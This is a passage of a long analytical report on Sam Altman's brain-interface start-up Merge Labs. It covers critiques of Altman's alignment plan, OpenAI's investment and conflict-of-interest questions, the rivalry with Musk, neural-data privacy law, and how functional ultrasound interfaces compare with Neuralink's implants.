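If brain interfaces cannot solve alignment, a good outcome depends on the first step of Altman's 2025 plan, which is to solve it. Mowshowitz complains that Altman names the problem without offering a method. Altman also doesn't explain how users could have a lot of freedom if every AI acts towards what humanity collectively wants, or who would decide what humanity wants. He leaves these questions for society to discuss, but Mowshowitz thinks the singularity can be gentle only if people find the right answers.

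Mowshowitz also rejects Altman's confidence that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that people cannot adapt to being killed, to losing the resources they need to survive, or to competition from something sufficiently more capable than they are. Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people plausibly did all this in 10,000 BCE, so the prediction means little more than that humans will be alive.

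Some of this criticism is harsh on a short essay that offers its plan only as what the best path "might be", and researchers often set a goal before they have a method. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects more specifically that the example of social media feeds makes alignment look like choosing long-term goals over short-term ones, when engineers may be unable to give a superintelligence any goal they choose. Jeffrey Ladish, another commentator on AI risk, replies that the target seems right to him, though he finds Altman "wildly optimistic". They disagree about how hard alignment is and how to describe it, but neither suggests that merging could replace it.

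### If alignment has to come first

The four objections would largely disappear if every powerful AI system were aligned, including those not connected to anyone's brain, but merging would then not be what made AI safe. An aligned AI would have no reason to take over its user's brain, and it would respect the user's wishes even if it had the power to change them. The slowness of human thought would matter less, because the AI would act for people's benefit in the meantime. People without implants would be protected too.

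Sutskever's proposal and Altman's 2025 plan follow this order. Musk's argument does not, because he expects the connection itself to stop the AI from turning on people. Altman's 2017 essay has the same weakness.

Whether alignment must come before merging also affects how urgent the technology is. If Musk is right, any delay is dangerous, but if alignment comes first, a company can spend decades developing its device without leaving people less safe. The company also has good reason not to let a powerful AI write to healthy people's brains until researchers know how to align it.

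## The view that the venture is mainly a business move

OpenAI and Altman could have commercial reasons for backing Merge Labs whether or not merging would make anyone safer. OpenAI earns money when people use its models, and a brain interface would give it a new way to reach users. Altman also has a long-running feud with Elon Musk, who owns the best-known company in the field.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* suggests that Merge could become "a remote control for OpenAI’s software" and calls the deal circular. OpenAI's money and technical help improve Merge's chances. If Merge succeeds, its devices would bring users to OpenAI, which would justify the investment.

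### What OpenAI could gain

People mostly reach ChatGPT through phones, computers and browsers that other companies make. OpenAI is already trying to build its own hardware, and in 2025 it bought io, the start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to develop a device without a screen. According to the commentary site CAFE, Apple has announced support for brain interfaces and Meta is building neural controls for its Orion glasses. Whoever controls the device can choose which AI answers by default, much as phone makers now choose the default search engine.

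OpenAI could also easily afford a stake in an interface that may never work. Even if it had paid for the entire round, the cost would have been about 0.03 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in the spring of 2026.

Distribution is a weaker explanation for the near future. TechInformed quotes Merge as planning to "think in decades rather than years", so its devices will not bring customers to ChatGPT soon. OpenAI also did not announce exclusive rights, and Merge might one day connect its users to a competitor's AI.

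Other investors may have been betting on the field as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* notes that Gabe Newell already has a brain technology company, Starfish Neuroscience. The article ranks Merge second only to Neuralink among American companies by funding, but WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* puts Synchron's total at $345 million, more than the $252 million Merge raised.

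Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes Silicon Valley investors as expecting AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. This makes the merge a prediction about what people will buy. An investor could profit from people's fear of falling behind without believing that merging would protect them. But the business explanation still needs part of the theory of merging to be true, because Merge can't sell many devices to healthy people unless they want to connect their brains to AI.

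### The conflict of interest

A conflict of interest arises when someone who should act for one party has a reason to favour another. The person need not be dishonest, and their decision may still be a good one. Altman runs OpenAI and sits on Merge's board, so he has duties to both companies when they do business with each other.

The interests of OpenAI and Merge's existing owners differ most clearly over price. Neither company has disclosed how much OpenAI invested, but $100 million can serve as an illustration. If Merge was worth $850 million including the new money, that sum would buy about 12 percent of the shares. At half that valuation, it would buy about 24 percent. A lower valuation would therefore benefit OpenAI at the expense of Merge's existing owners. The same conflict applies to OpenAI's technical help, since Merge gains if OpenAI charges little for it. In its announcement,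 OpenAI promises to collaborate but gives no terms.

It is less clear that Altman himself would gain. TechCrunch described Merge as a start-up he "owns", but Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that he holds no equity in it. The later account is more specific and fits the *Financial Times* report that he would not invest. If it is right, a rise in Merge's value would not directly make him richer, though it could enrich his co-founders, including Blania and Herbig, who are keeping their jobs at Tools for Humanity, another company he backs. Altman may also value influence over a technology he has wanted for years, and he could receive shares later.

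Nobody has said publicly who at OpenAI approved the investment. Levingston and colleagues reported that Altman had encouraged it, and at the August 2025 dinner he said he would like OpenAI to do the deal. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a board vote or anyone stepping aside from the decision because of a personal interest. Fintool's *OpenAI Bets $252M on Altman's Brain-Computer Startup, Challenging Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the investment "underwent independent board review". The article is poor evidence that a review took place, because a software agent wrote it, it wrongly attributes the whole $252 million to OpenAI, and the quotation does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

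OpenAI has a procedure for such cases. After Altman's brief removal in 2023, a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, and strengthened its policy on them. Jin and Clark's *Journal* investigation, *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (2026), reports that the board never disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy covers a company that an executive co-founded but owns no part of.

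Even a recusal might have left Altman a large role. In court in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with the fusion company Helion had meant. According to GeekWire, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." By that definition, he could have proposed the Merge investment and argued for it while still counting himself as recused, as long as others made the final decision. Employees might find it hard to reject a proposal they know their chief executive wants.

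### Deals with other companies Altman backs

Merge is one of many companies with ties to both Altman and OpenAI. Molo showed the court a list of nine, and Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. They included $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. Merge's absence from the list proves little, because OpenAI did not announce its investment in Merge until two weeks after the valuation date.

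| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (nuclear fusion) | About one-third of the company | Agreements on future power; OpenAI declined to invest |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | Worth over $600 million in 2024, sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership |
| Oklo (nuclear fission) | Investor | Commercial agreement, according to TechCrunch |
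| Rain AI (AI chips) | Connected to Altman, according to TechCrunch | Investment by the OpenAI Startup Fund |
| Merge Labs | Co-founder and director, reportedly without shares | Investment and joint research |

Altman does own shares in Helion, and he proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round that would have valued the company at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. His stake, worth about $1.65 billion at the lower valuation, would have risen on paper to roughly $10 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on promises to demonstrate its technology. Business Today reports that Altman was recused from the formal decision, but that some employees avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

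OpenAI turned the investment down, which is evidence that the company can refuse its chief executive. But it signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has cited that contract to prospective investors. A company can therefore benefit from a connection to OpenAI without receiving any of OpenAI's money. OpenAI's name and promised technical help may also have mattered to the other investors in Merge's round.

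Altman's holding in Cerebras is tiny beside the company's $10 billion contract, so it's unlikely to have motivated the deal. He held a large stake in Reddit when he took part in the negotiations with it, but he testified that the board had asked him to do so because he knew the background, and that it would approve any final terms. Oklo and Rain AI do not appear on the court's list. Altman may have sold his holdings in them before the end of 2025, or Musk's lawyers may have counted OpenAI's dealings differently from TechCrunch.

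### Scrutiny in court, in Congress and from investors

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether investments by nonprofits artificially raise the value of start-ups in which the nonprofits' executives have an interest. The letter discusses Helion and does not mention Merge. The committee requested a briefing and every document since 2015 about OpenAI's audit committee and conflict policies, with a deadline of 22 May. If the audit committee reviewed the Merge deal, the request would cover its papers on the deal.

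The letter also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has stakes in two start-ups Altman backs and in Altman's family fund. Recusal is a safeguard that depends on independent people making the decision. If Altman steps aside and a colleague with financial ties to him decides instead, much of the conflict remains.

Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before its planned listing. Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, quote the attorneys general as arguing that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he owns no shares in it directly. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* explains the attorneys general's concern that state pension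 funds and small investors would automatically acquire OpenAI shares through index funds. Some existing shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through a listing and suggested board chair Bret Taylor as a successor.

Taylor defended Altman in court, calling him "forthright" with the board, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports, and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. Taylor is in a position to know what Altman disclosed, but he also has an interest in showing that his board supervised Altman properly. Altman's critics have interests too. James Comer, the committee's chairman, had supported Musk's government cost-cutting project the year before. However, the main facts about Altman's holdings come from a court exhibit and his own testimony, so they don't depend on anyone's motives.

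### The rivalry with Musk

Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Musk supplied much of its early money, $38 million by his own account. He left the board in 2018 after clashing with Altman. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the following year. In 2023 Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, which later became part of his rocket company SpaceX.

Musk's lawsuit accuses Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a return to nonprofit status. Musk also alleged self-dealing, citing Helion as an example. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI argued that Musk had supported the move to a for-profit company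 and wanted sole control of it, and that his real aim was to undermine a competitor to xAI.

Closing arguments ended in mid-May 2026, and a jury of nine was due to begin deliberating the following Monday. According to Analytics Drift, the verdict would be advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision on liability. The case concerns OpenAI's conversion and Altman's dealings with companies he partly owned, so either verdict would establish little about Merge.

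Given the feud between Altman and Musk, Merge can look like an attack on Neuralink. Altman has explored other businesses that would compete with Musk's. In the summer of 2025 he approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office has invested, about a partnership with OpenAI that would have included data centres in space. OpenAI might have bought the company or taken a controlling stake.

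Most talk of a rivalry over Merge comes from the press, though. The *Financial Times* wrote that the two companies would be in direct competition, Engadget put "rival" in its headline, and Gizmodo predicted that Musk and Altman "could be battling" over brain chips. OpenAI's announcement does not mention Neuralink, and neither do the passages of Merge's launch statement that TechCrunch, WIRED and Tom's Hardware quote. Merge does contrast its approach with electrodes and brain implants, but that contrast applies to several other companies as well as Neuralink.

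Altman may enjoy competing with Musk, but he had earlier invested in Neuralink, so he apparently wanted a brain interface to exist even if Musk's company built it. Investors and advisers still move between the two camps. Thrive Capital, for example, is closely associated with Altman and has backed Neuralink.

### Brain data as a commercial asset

A brain-interface company could also profit from its recordings. AI developers can gather text from the internet, but they need a device and a willing person to record brain activity. WIRED reports that Synchron is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on foundation models trained on large amounts of brain data, which could make interfaces easier to use and more capable. Bashkansky writes that Conduit is collecting "immense quantities" of neural data, and imagines AI companies training their models by 2030 to work directly with Conduit's encoded thoughts.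 Conduit's accuracy improves more slowly as its data grows, so the company has good reason to gather as much as it can.

The OpenAI Startup Fund made a second investment in the field in October 2026, backing Coherence Neuro alongside Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. Coherence Neuro raised $45 million to develop a coin-sized implant that detects brain tumours and treats them with electrical pulses. Infobae reports that surgeons in Melbourne placed the device in three patients for about 30 minutes while removing their tumours, and that a test in seven more is under way.

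Ben Woodington, Coherence's chief executive, told WIRED that nothing in its contracts gives OpenAI access to brain or health data. He expects such data to become valuable, and TecnoAndroid's *Coherence Neuro* quotes him saying that AI companies seem to agree. OpenAI has a closer relationship with Merge, since it invested directly and promised to work on models with the company, but it has made no comparable public statement about Merge's data. Merge may have no human recordings to share yet, but the AI that OpenAI describes would have to learn from each user's signals. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who could store those signals or use them to train other models.

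Merge promised at launch that its technology would be "privacy preserving," but that leaves the same questions open, and American law only partly resolves them. Colorado amended its privacy act in April 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive, so companies generally need a person's consent to process it. But the amendment, HB24-1058, defines the protected data as data used or intended to be used to identify people. A device that turns thoughts into commands has a different purpose, so its recordings might fall outside the definition.

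California, where Merge is based, passed a similar law in 2024, SB 1223, which lets consumers limit how businesses use their neural data. It covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes information inferred from non-neural data. The exclusion could matter for Merge because ultrasound detects changes in blood flow, from which software infers what neurons are doing. A court might well decide that blood flow in the brain counts as neural activity, but the wording is open to dispute. The MIND Act, a bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies should handle neural data. None of these measures would prevent OpenAI from training on a Merge user's recordings if the user had agreed.

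### What money and rivalry do not explain

Altman reportedly has no shares in Merge and no daily role there, which is the best answer to the charge that he is enriching himself and makes Merge very different from Helion. But there is still a conflict between his two positions, even if he co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity", as OpenAI says. OpenAI did a deal with a company its chief executive had helped to start outside his job, and a conflict policy should cover that kind of deal.

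Altman's record also counts against rivalry as the main motive. He was already writing about a merge in 2015, when he and Musk were still allies. But a long-held belief can also lead someone to favour a project, perhaps more strongly than a small shareholding would. Altman has argued for ten years that something like this should exist, and that position may be harder to give up than shares.

The commercial explanation fits OpenAI better than it fits Altman. OpenAI says it invested because brain interfaces would help people use AI, and the Coherence deal suggests that its interest in the field extends beyond companies Altman helped to found. OpenAI could answer most of the remaining questions about Merge by publishing how much it invested, who approved the investment and on what terms it may use brain data.

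## Whether ultrasound can deliver what these views need

The arguments for and against a brain interface, and the business plan behind it, depend on what the technology can do and how soon. Merge has published no results, so the evidence comes from its founders' earlier research, other laboratories and competing companies. This evidence supports some parts of the proposed method much better than others.

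### How the method would read the brain

Active neurons use more energy, and blood flow to them increases within a second or two. Functional ultrasound imaging detects this change. A probe sends high-frequency sound into the brain, red blood cells reflect some of it, and software uses the echoes to map how much blood is moving where.

Conventional ultrasound can follow blood only in the brain's major arteries. *Emerging imaging methods to study whole-brain function in rodent models* explains that newer scanners send flat waves across the whole field of view instead of sweeping a narrow beam over it, and take thousands of images per second. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio more than 50-fold, enough to detect small vessels where blood moves at about a millimetre per second. In 2011 Macé and colleagues used the technique to watch part of a rat's cortex respond when they stimulated its whiskers.

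Blood flow is an imperfect guide to what neurons are doing. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the smallest detail that functional ultrasound can resolve at about 0.1 millimetres. A cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons, which do not appear separately in the image. A scanner can take several images per second, but blood flow responds so slowly that the effective time resolution is only one to two seconds.

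Merge hopes to get a better signal with acoustic reporters. Some microbes float by building gas-filled protein shells called gas vesicles. Gas reflects sound much more strongly than watery tissue does, so a cell that builds these shells shows up on an ultrasound scan. Shapiro's laboratory put the genes for the shells first into bacteria and later into human cells, and imaged both inside living mice.

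These first reporters show where cells are, but an interface also has to detect when they are active. In 2023 Shapiro's group described a version that gives a stronger echo when it binds calcium, which flows into neurons when they fire. Such a sensor could detect activity without waiting for the slow response of the blood. The group tested it in mammalian cells inside living animals, using a drug to trigger the calcium signal. That is much easier than tracking large numbers of neurons as they fire naturally in a human brain.

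Neurons do not make gas vesicles, so they would need added genes to do so. Merge has not said how it would deliver these genes, but Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* assumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a sufficient dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The immune system might also attack cells that make microbial proteins.

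The history of optogenetics gives some idea of how long this could take. The method uses genes from algae and other microbes to make chosen neurons respond to light. Researchers first used it to control neurons in 2005, and three of its pioneers shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. According to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in the first half of 2027 whether to approve an optogenetic injection for people with severe vision loss. The decision would come more than twenty years after the first experiments, even though the treatment only has to reach the eye.

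### How it would write to the brain

Ultrasound can also change brain activity. When several beams meet at one point, they alter the pressure around the cells there and change how often those cells fire, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarizes a *Nature* article about Merge. Doctors already use more powerful focused ultrasound to destroy diseased tissue.

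Several small trials have tested the gentler form in people. In one, patients with severe opioid addiction received a single 20-minute treatment aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that their cravings fell for up to 90 days. Early studies of chronic pain found relief lasting up to a week in some patients, according to Fox News' *China’s ultrasound brain tech race heats up*. The Chinese company Gestala is developing a device to treat chronic pain in clinics.

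The risks and the mechanism are less clear. Avvenire describes a patient in another trial who suffered tiny brain haemorrhages, probably because too much energy reached one spot. The company involved withheld the full data to protect its technology. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted in *Implantable acousto-optic window for monitoring ultrasound-mediated neuromodulation in vivo* that scientists still had a limited understanding of how ultrasound affects neurons.

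These treatments raise or lower activity in a region of the brain. At best, the beam focuses on a spot a few millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. That may be precise enough to weaken a craving, but it would not put a sentence into someone's mind, and Sutskever's proposal requires transmitting an AI's whole understanding of a situation.

Sonogenetics might make writing more precise. It uses gene delivery to make chosen cells respond to ultrasound, so a broad beam affects only those cells. Merge has hinted at using it, according to the *Nature* article. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) lists what a commercial version needs: accurate genetic targeting, safe and lasting delivery, and ultrasound equipment that works outside the laboratory that invented it. Merge's reporters need the same three things, so an advance in gene delivery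 could help with both reading and writing.

The parts of the method have reached very different stages:

| Part of the method | Most advanced demonstration |
|---|---|
| Tracking brain activity through blood flow | People with an opening or a special window in the skull |
| Decoding intended movements from blood flow | Monkeys, in real time |
| Making cells visible with acoustic reporters | Cells inside living mice |
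| Sensing calcium with ultrasound | Cells inside living animals |
| Delivering the genes across a human brain | None |
| Changing brain activity with focused ultrasound | People, in small trials |
| Controlling chosen neurons with sonogenetics | Animals |

Imaging and stimulation can interfere with each other, so a device that does both may have to alternate between them or use different frequencies. Zhang describes systems that both read and write as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

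### The monkey experiments

The best evidence that ultrasound can read intentions comes from two studies that Norman and Shapiro worked on at Caltech. In the first, published in 2021, Norman and colleagues imaged the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movements, while monkeys prepared to move their eyes or hands. Using data from a single attempt, they could predict whether the monkey was about to move, whether it would use its eyes or a hand, and whether it would go left or right. But they analysed the recordings afterwards, so the monkeys did not control anything.

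In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023), Griggs, Norman and colleagues gave two monkeys control of a brain–machine interface that used ultrasound. Surgeons removed a piece of each monkey's skull but left the dura, the outer membrane covering the brain, intact. The researchers placed an ultrasound probe on the dura in each of 24 sessions.

In the main task, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen for about five seconds. A target flashed to one side for 0.4 seconds, and the monkey had to remember its position for about another five seconds before looking towards it. The software learned from 100 successful attempts which patterns of blood flow preceded each movement. After that, the monkey kept its eyes on the centre while the software predicted the planned movement from the last three ultrasound images, which covered 1.5 seconds, and moved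 a cursor accordingly. The monkey got a large sip of juice if the prediction was right and a small one if it was wrong.

The results were clearly better than chance, but they differed a great deal between the two animals. These are the averages for sessions in which the software could also use data from an earlier day:

| Task | Guessing | Better monkey | Other monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movement, left or right (correct) | 50% | 80% | 67% |
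| Hand movement, left or right (correct) | 50% | 65% | Not tested |
| Eye movement, eight directions (average error) | 90° | 38° | 71° |

Caltech announced average errors of less than 40 degrees for the eight directions, but only one of the two monkeys did that well. The other did better than chance but often pointed the cursor well away from the target.

The study's most promising result was how long the software kept working. Electrodes tend not to pick up the same neurons from one day to the next, so their software usually needs retraining. With ultrasound, the researchers could line up a new image with an old one in under a minute by using blood vessels as landmarks. In one session the software worked well with data recorded 42 days earlier. In the 2021 study, ultrasound images taken through the dura stayed nearly as clear for two and a half years.

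The speed and accuracy were less impressive. Griggs and colleagues concede that their results are comparable to those of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp and doesn't require a hole in the skull. They expect ultrasound to improve faster than EEG. Most of each image contributed nothing to the predictions, so moving the probe could help. They also want to image a whole volume instead of one thin slice, and to replace their simple decoder with neural networks trained on data from many sessions. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades in the lateral intraparietal area* (Griggs, Norman and colleagues, 2025) later examined how the brain region that plans eye movements is laid out, which should make it easier to decide where to aim a probe.

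### How much information the monkeys sent

Researchers often compare brain interfaces with a formula for the information in a single choice:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options, P is the proportion of choices that the system gets right, and B is the number of bits. The first term is what a perfect system would send, which is 3 bits for eight options. The other two terms subtract the information lost to errors. If the system picks at random, they cancel the first term and B is zero.

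In the better of the two eight-direction sessions that Griggs and colleagues present as examples, the software was right 45 percent of the time:

B = 3 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 + 0.55 × log₂(0.55/7) = 3 − 0.52 − 2.02 = 0.46 bits

With two directions and 80 percent accuracy, the same formula gives 0.28 bits. The monkey therefore sent more information with eight directions, even though the software was wrong more than half the time.

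To get a speed, B has to be divided by the time each choice takes. The answer depends on how much of the experiment counts:

| Time counted | Seconds per choice | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trial, including the rest before the next one | About 20 | 0.02 |
| The flash of the target and the memory period | 5.4 | 0.09 |
| Only the images used for the prediction | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The lowest figure understates what the technology can do because the researchers built long pauses into the task, while the highest overstates it by leaving out the 0.8 seconds the system took to produce each image. The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. In the experiment, most errors were on options next to the correct one, so the monkey sent somewhat more than 0.46 bits.

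Even at the generous rate, a typist who sends 10 bits per second is about 30 times faster. Zhang mentions a higher accuracy of above 70 percent for eight directions in offline analysis. This does not match the results of Griggs and colleagues. If Zhang's figure is correct, the highest rate rises to about 0.9 bits per second, which is still less than a tenth of the typist's.

Blood flow responds so slowly that its response to one burst of brain activity has not finished when the next begins. This overlap smooths out the signal and limits the rate at which it can carry information, which a delay alone would not do. If a device could make only one choice every 1.5 seconds, it would have to choose correctly among about 33,000 options each time to match the typist.

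Faster imaging might recover some of what the smoothing hides. Griggs and colleagues cite research by Dizeux and colleagues, who took 100 images per second and tracked changes in blood flow as they spread through the layers of the cortex within hundredths of a second. Dizeux and colleagues analyzed the images afterward, and the Caltech team's equipment could not do that analysis live. The calcium sensors would be a more direct solution, but they are much less developed.

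The monkeys controlled a cursor during the experiment despite the slow signal, so it is too strong to say, as Il Sole 24 Ore does in its summary of the *Nature* article, that the signal makes it impossible to read a patient's intentions in real time. But Avvenire reports that a researcher consulted by *Nature* did not expect the problem to be easy to overcome. A device that takes a second or two to recognise an intention could select a song or call a nurse, but it would struggle to transcribe a sentence as someone thinks it.

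Ultrasound may be better suited to treating mental illness. Moods change over minutes or hours, so a two-second delay hardly matters, and they involve several brain regions, some of them deep. Griggs and colleagues suggest a device that detects an abnormal mood and adjusts ultrasound stimulation in response. Such a device fits Merge's stated aim of supporting healthier brain states much better than Altman's wish to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

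### What researchers have seen in people

Most studies in people have used existing openings in the skull. In 2024 Claire Rabut, Shapiro and colleagues reported on a man who needed his skull rebuilt after a brain injury. They designed a plastic replacement with a window that let ultrasound through. They recorded his brain activity outside the operating theatre as he played a connect-the-dots video game and strummed a guitar, and they could tell from the images when he was playing the game.

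*Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* describes a bedside test on severely comatose people who were missing part of the skull after surgery. The researchers played sounds and detected responses in the brain's hearing region in three patients. A patient close to regaining consciousness showed activity in a region at the front of the brain that handles more complex thought, but this activity did not follow the sounds. Forest did related work before its founders split up. It worked with medical centres in Los Angeles and detected signals linked to hearing in people with brain injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

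Another study, *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound*, addresses a weakness of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the standard way to map activity throughout the human brain. An fMRI scanner is large and expensive, and the person inside has to keep still. Ultrasound equipment could let people walk or talk to others during a recording, as any everyday interface must.

These studies show that ultrasound can detect activity in a human brain when the skull does not block it. Recognising that someone is playing a game or hearing a sound is much easier than working out what they want to do. Zhang notes that all the evidence for decoding intended movements comes from animals.

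The human studies also cast doubt on one of Merge's claims. Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can image huge areas of the brain, or even all of it, while still showing details of 0.1 millimetres. Higher-frequency sound shows finer detail because its wavelength is shorter, but tissue absorbs it sooner. Griggs and colleagues achieved 0.1 millimetres at 15.6 megahertz and imaged about 2 centimetres into the brain. The study of comatose patients used half that frequency and got a resolution of 0.3 millimetres, so the smallest volume it could show was 27 times larger. Neither experiment imaged the whole brain at 0.1 millimetres.

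### Why "non-invasive" is still an aim

Bone absorbs ultrasound and distorts what gets through. A short review, *Innovation focus in 2023*, called the monkey interface "non-implanted", although the researchers had to remove part of the skull to use it. The review listed getting a signal through intact bone as a future challenge.

Shapiro was more careful when he told Core Memory that the goal was "ultimately" for the technology to be "non-invasive enough" for as many people as possible. BCI Intel describes reporters that ultrasound could detect from outside the skull, but that is an ambition for a later device, and the first device may sit on the dura.

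A device on top of the dura would leave the membrane intact, which lowers the risk of serious infections such as meningitis. Griggs and colleagues calculate that a probe like theirs would fit through a single burr hole, which neurosurgeons routinely drill and which is about 14 millimetres wide. Altman objected that Neuralink's implant kills neurons, and a device on the dura would avoid that. It would still require a hole in the skull, which would be hard to sell to a healthy person who can use a phone.

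Another option is to replace a piece of skull with a material that ultrasound can pass through. Kim, Rabut and colleagues designed a stiff, lightweight material for this purpose and imaged the brains of mice through it for more than four months (*Microscale acoustic metamaterials as conformal sonotransparent skull prostheses*, 2023). A person would need one operation to fit such a window, but the electronics could stay outside the head, where an engineer could repair or replace them without more surgery.

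Even a headset that worked through the skull would not make Merge's full method non-invasive, because the user would also need the acoustic reporters. People can take off a headset, and a surgeon can remove an implant, but it would be difficult to remove a new gene from neurons throughout the brain. Prospective users would have to weigh a change to their cells that might last for life.

### Neuralink's lead

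Neuralink accepts more surgery in return for a much better signal, because its electrodes do not have to wait for the blood to respond.

| | Neuralink | Merge's proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Through the skull and into brain tissue | The first device may sit under the skull, on the dura |
| Depth | A few millimetres | About 2 centimetres in monkeys, deeper with less detail |
| Coverage | Small areas around the electrodes | Several regions at once, though only one thin slice in monkeys |
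| Delay in the signal | Thousandths of a second | 1–2 seconds, unless the reporters work |
| Speed | 8–10 bits per second for several participants | 0.02–0.3 bits per second in a monkey |
| People implanted | More than 30 | None |

Neuralink's speeds are reported by the company and were measured on a different kind of task, so the comparison with the monkeys is rough. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's announcements, reports that people without disabilities average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that one participant passed 10 in his first week. Some participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Griggs and colleagues cite another group's electrodes, which decoded speech at 62 words per minute, and an fMRI interface that produced about one character per minute. Ordinary speech, at about 160 words per minute, is much faster than any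 of these.

Reports of how many people have Neuralink implants differ mainly because they were published at different times. The company counted 21 participants in January 2026, and Infobae still wrote "at least" 21 in October. In November, Neuralink reported more than 30, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It also announced that the FDA had approved LINK, a pivotal trial large and rigorous enough to support an application to sell the device. Neuralink has reported no serious harm caused by the implant, but threads pulled out of the first patient's brain tissue, and the company had to change its procedure.

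Daily recalibration may also become less of a reason to prefer ultrasound over implants if Neuralink's results with new software hold up. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes software that learns from earlier recordings instead of starting each task from scratch. In one test, Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another and adjusted only 1 percent of it, and the model still worked better than the second participant's existing software.

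In November 2026 a Neuralink participant who cannot speak used his implant to give commands to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that he also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. New software recognised when he intended to speak, so he no longer had to press a button. Neuralink has already shown something close to what Altman said he wanted, though with the kind of implant he said he would never accept. It has tested these features on one person and has not published their speed or accuracy.

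Merge's hopes depend on reaching more of the brain than electrodes easily can. Extending electrodes to the whole brain means more surgery, while one ultrasound probe can cover several regions at different depths. That would matter for depression or addiction, and perhaps eventually for conveying experiences that involve much of the brain. Sending instructions to an AI may require only the speech and movement regions, which electrodes already read well.

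### Bridge Neurotech's bet on a wearable

Will Biederman's Bridge Neurotech, which wants to avoid both the surgery and the genes, came out of stealth in October 2026 with $13.5 million. Merge raised about 19 times as much. *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to use AI models to decode the blood-flow images.

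Biederman has worked on both of the approaches he now competes with. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants, and at Forest he led work on a miniature ultrasound device for the human brain. He told Infobae that he left to pursue a different vision. Only about a hundred people in the world have received an implanted BCI, and he thinks the risks of neurosurgery will keep most others from getting one, because people don't want a hole in their skull.

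Skin and bone dampen the brain's electrical signals, which is a familiar weakness of wearable devices. Infobae presents ultrasound as the answer, but bone also dampens ultrasound, and Bridge has not yet published evidence that it can recover enough of the signal. Its first study, in Redwood City, California, is open to healthy adults and to people with certain plastic skull implants. If the second group includes people whose implants let ultrasound through easily, the researchers can compare the two groups to measure how much bone weakens the signal.

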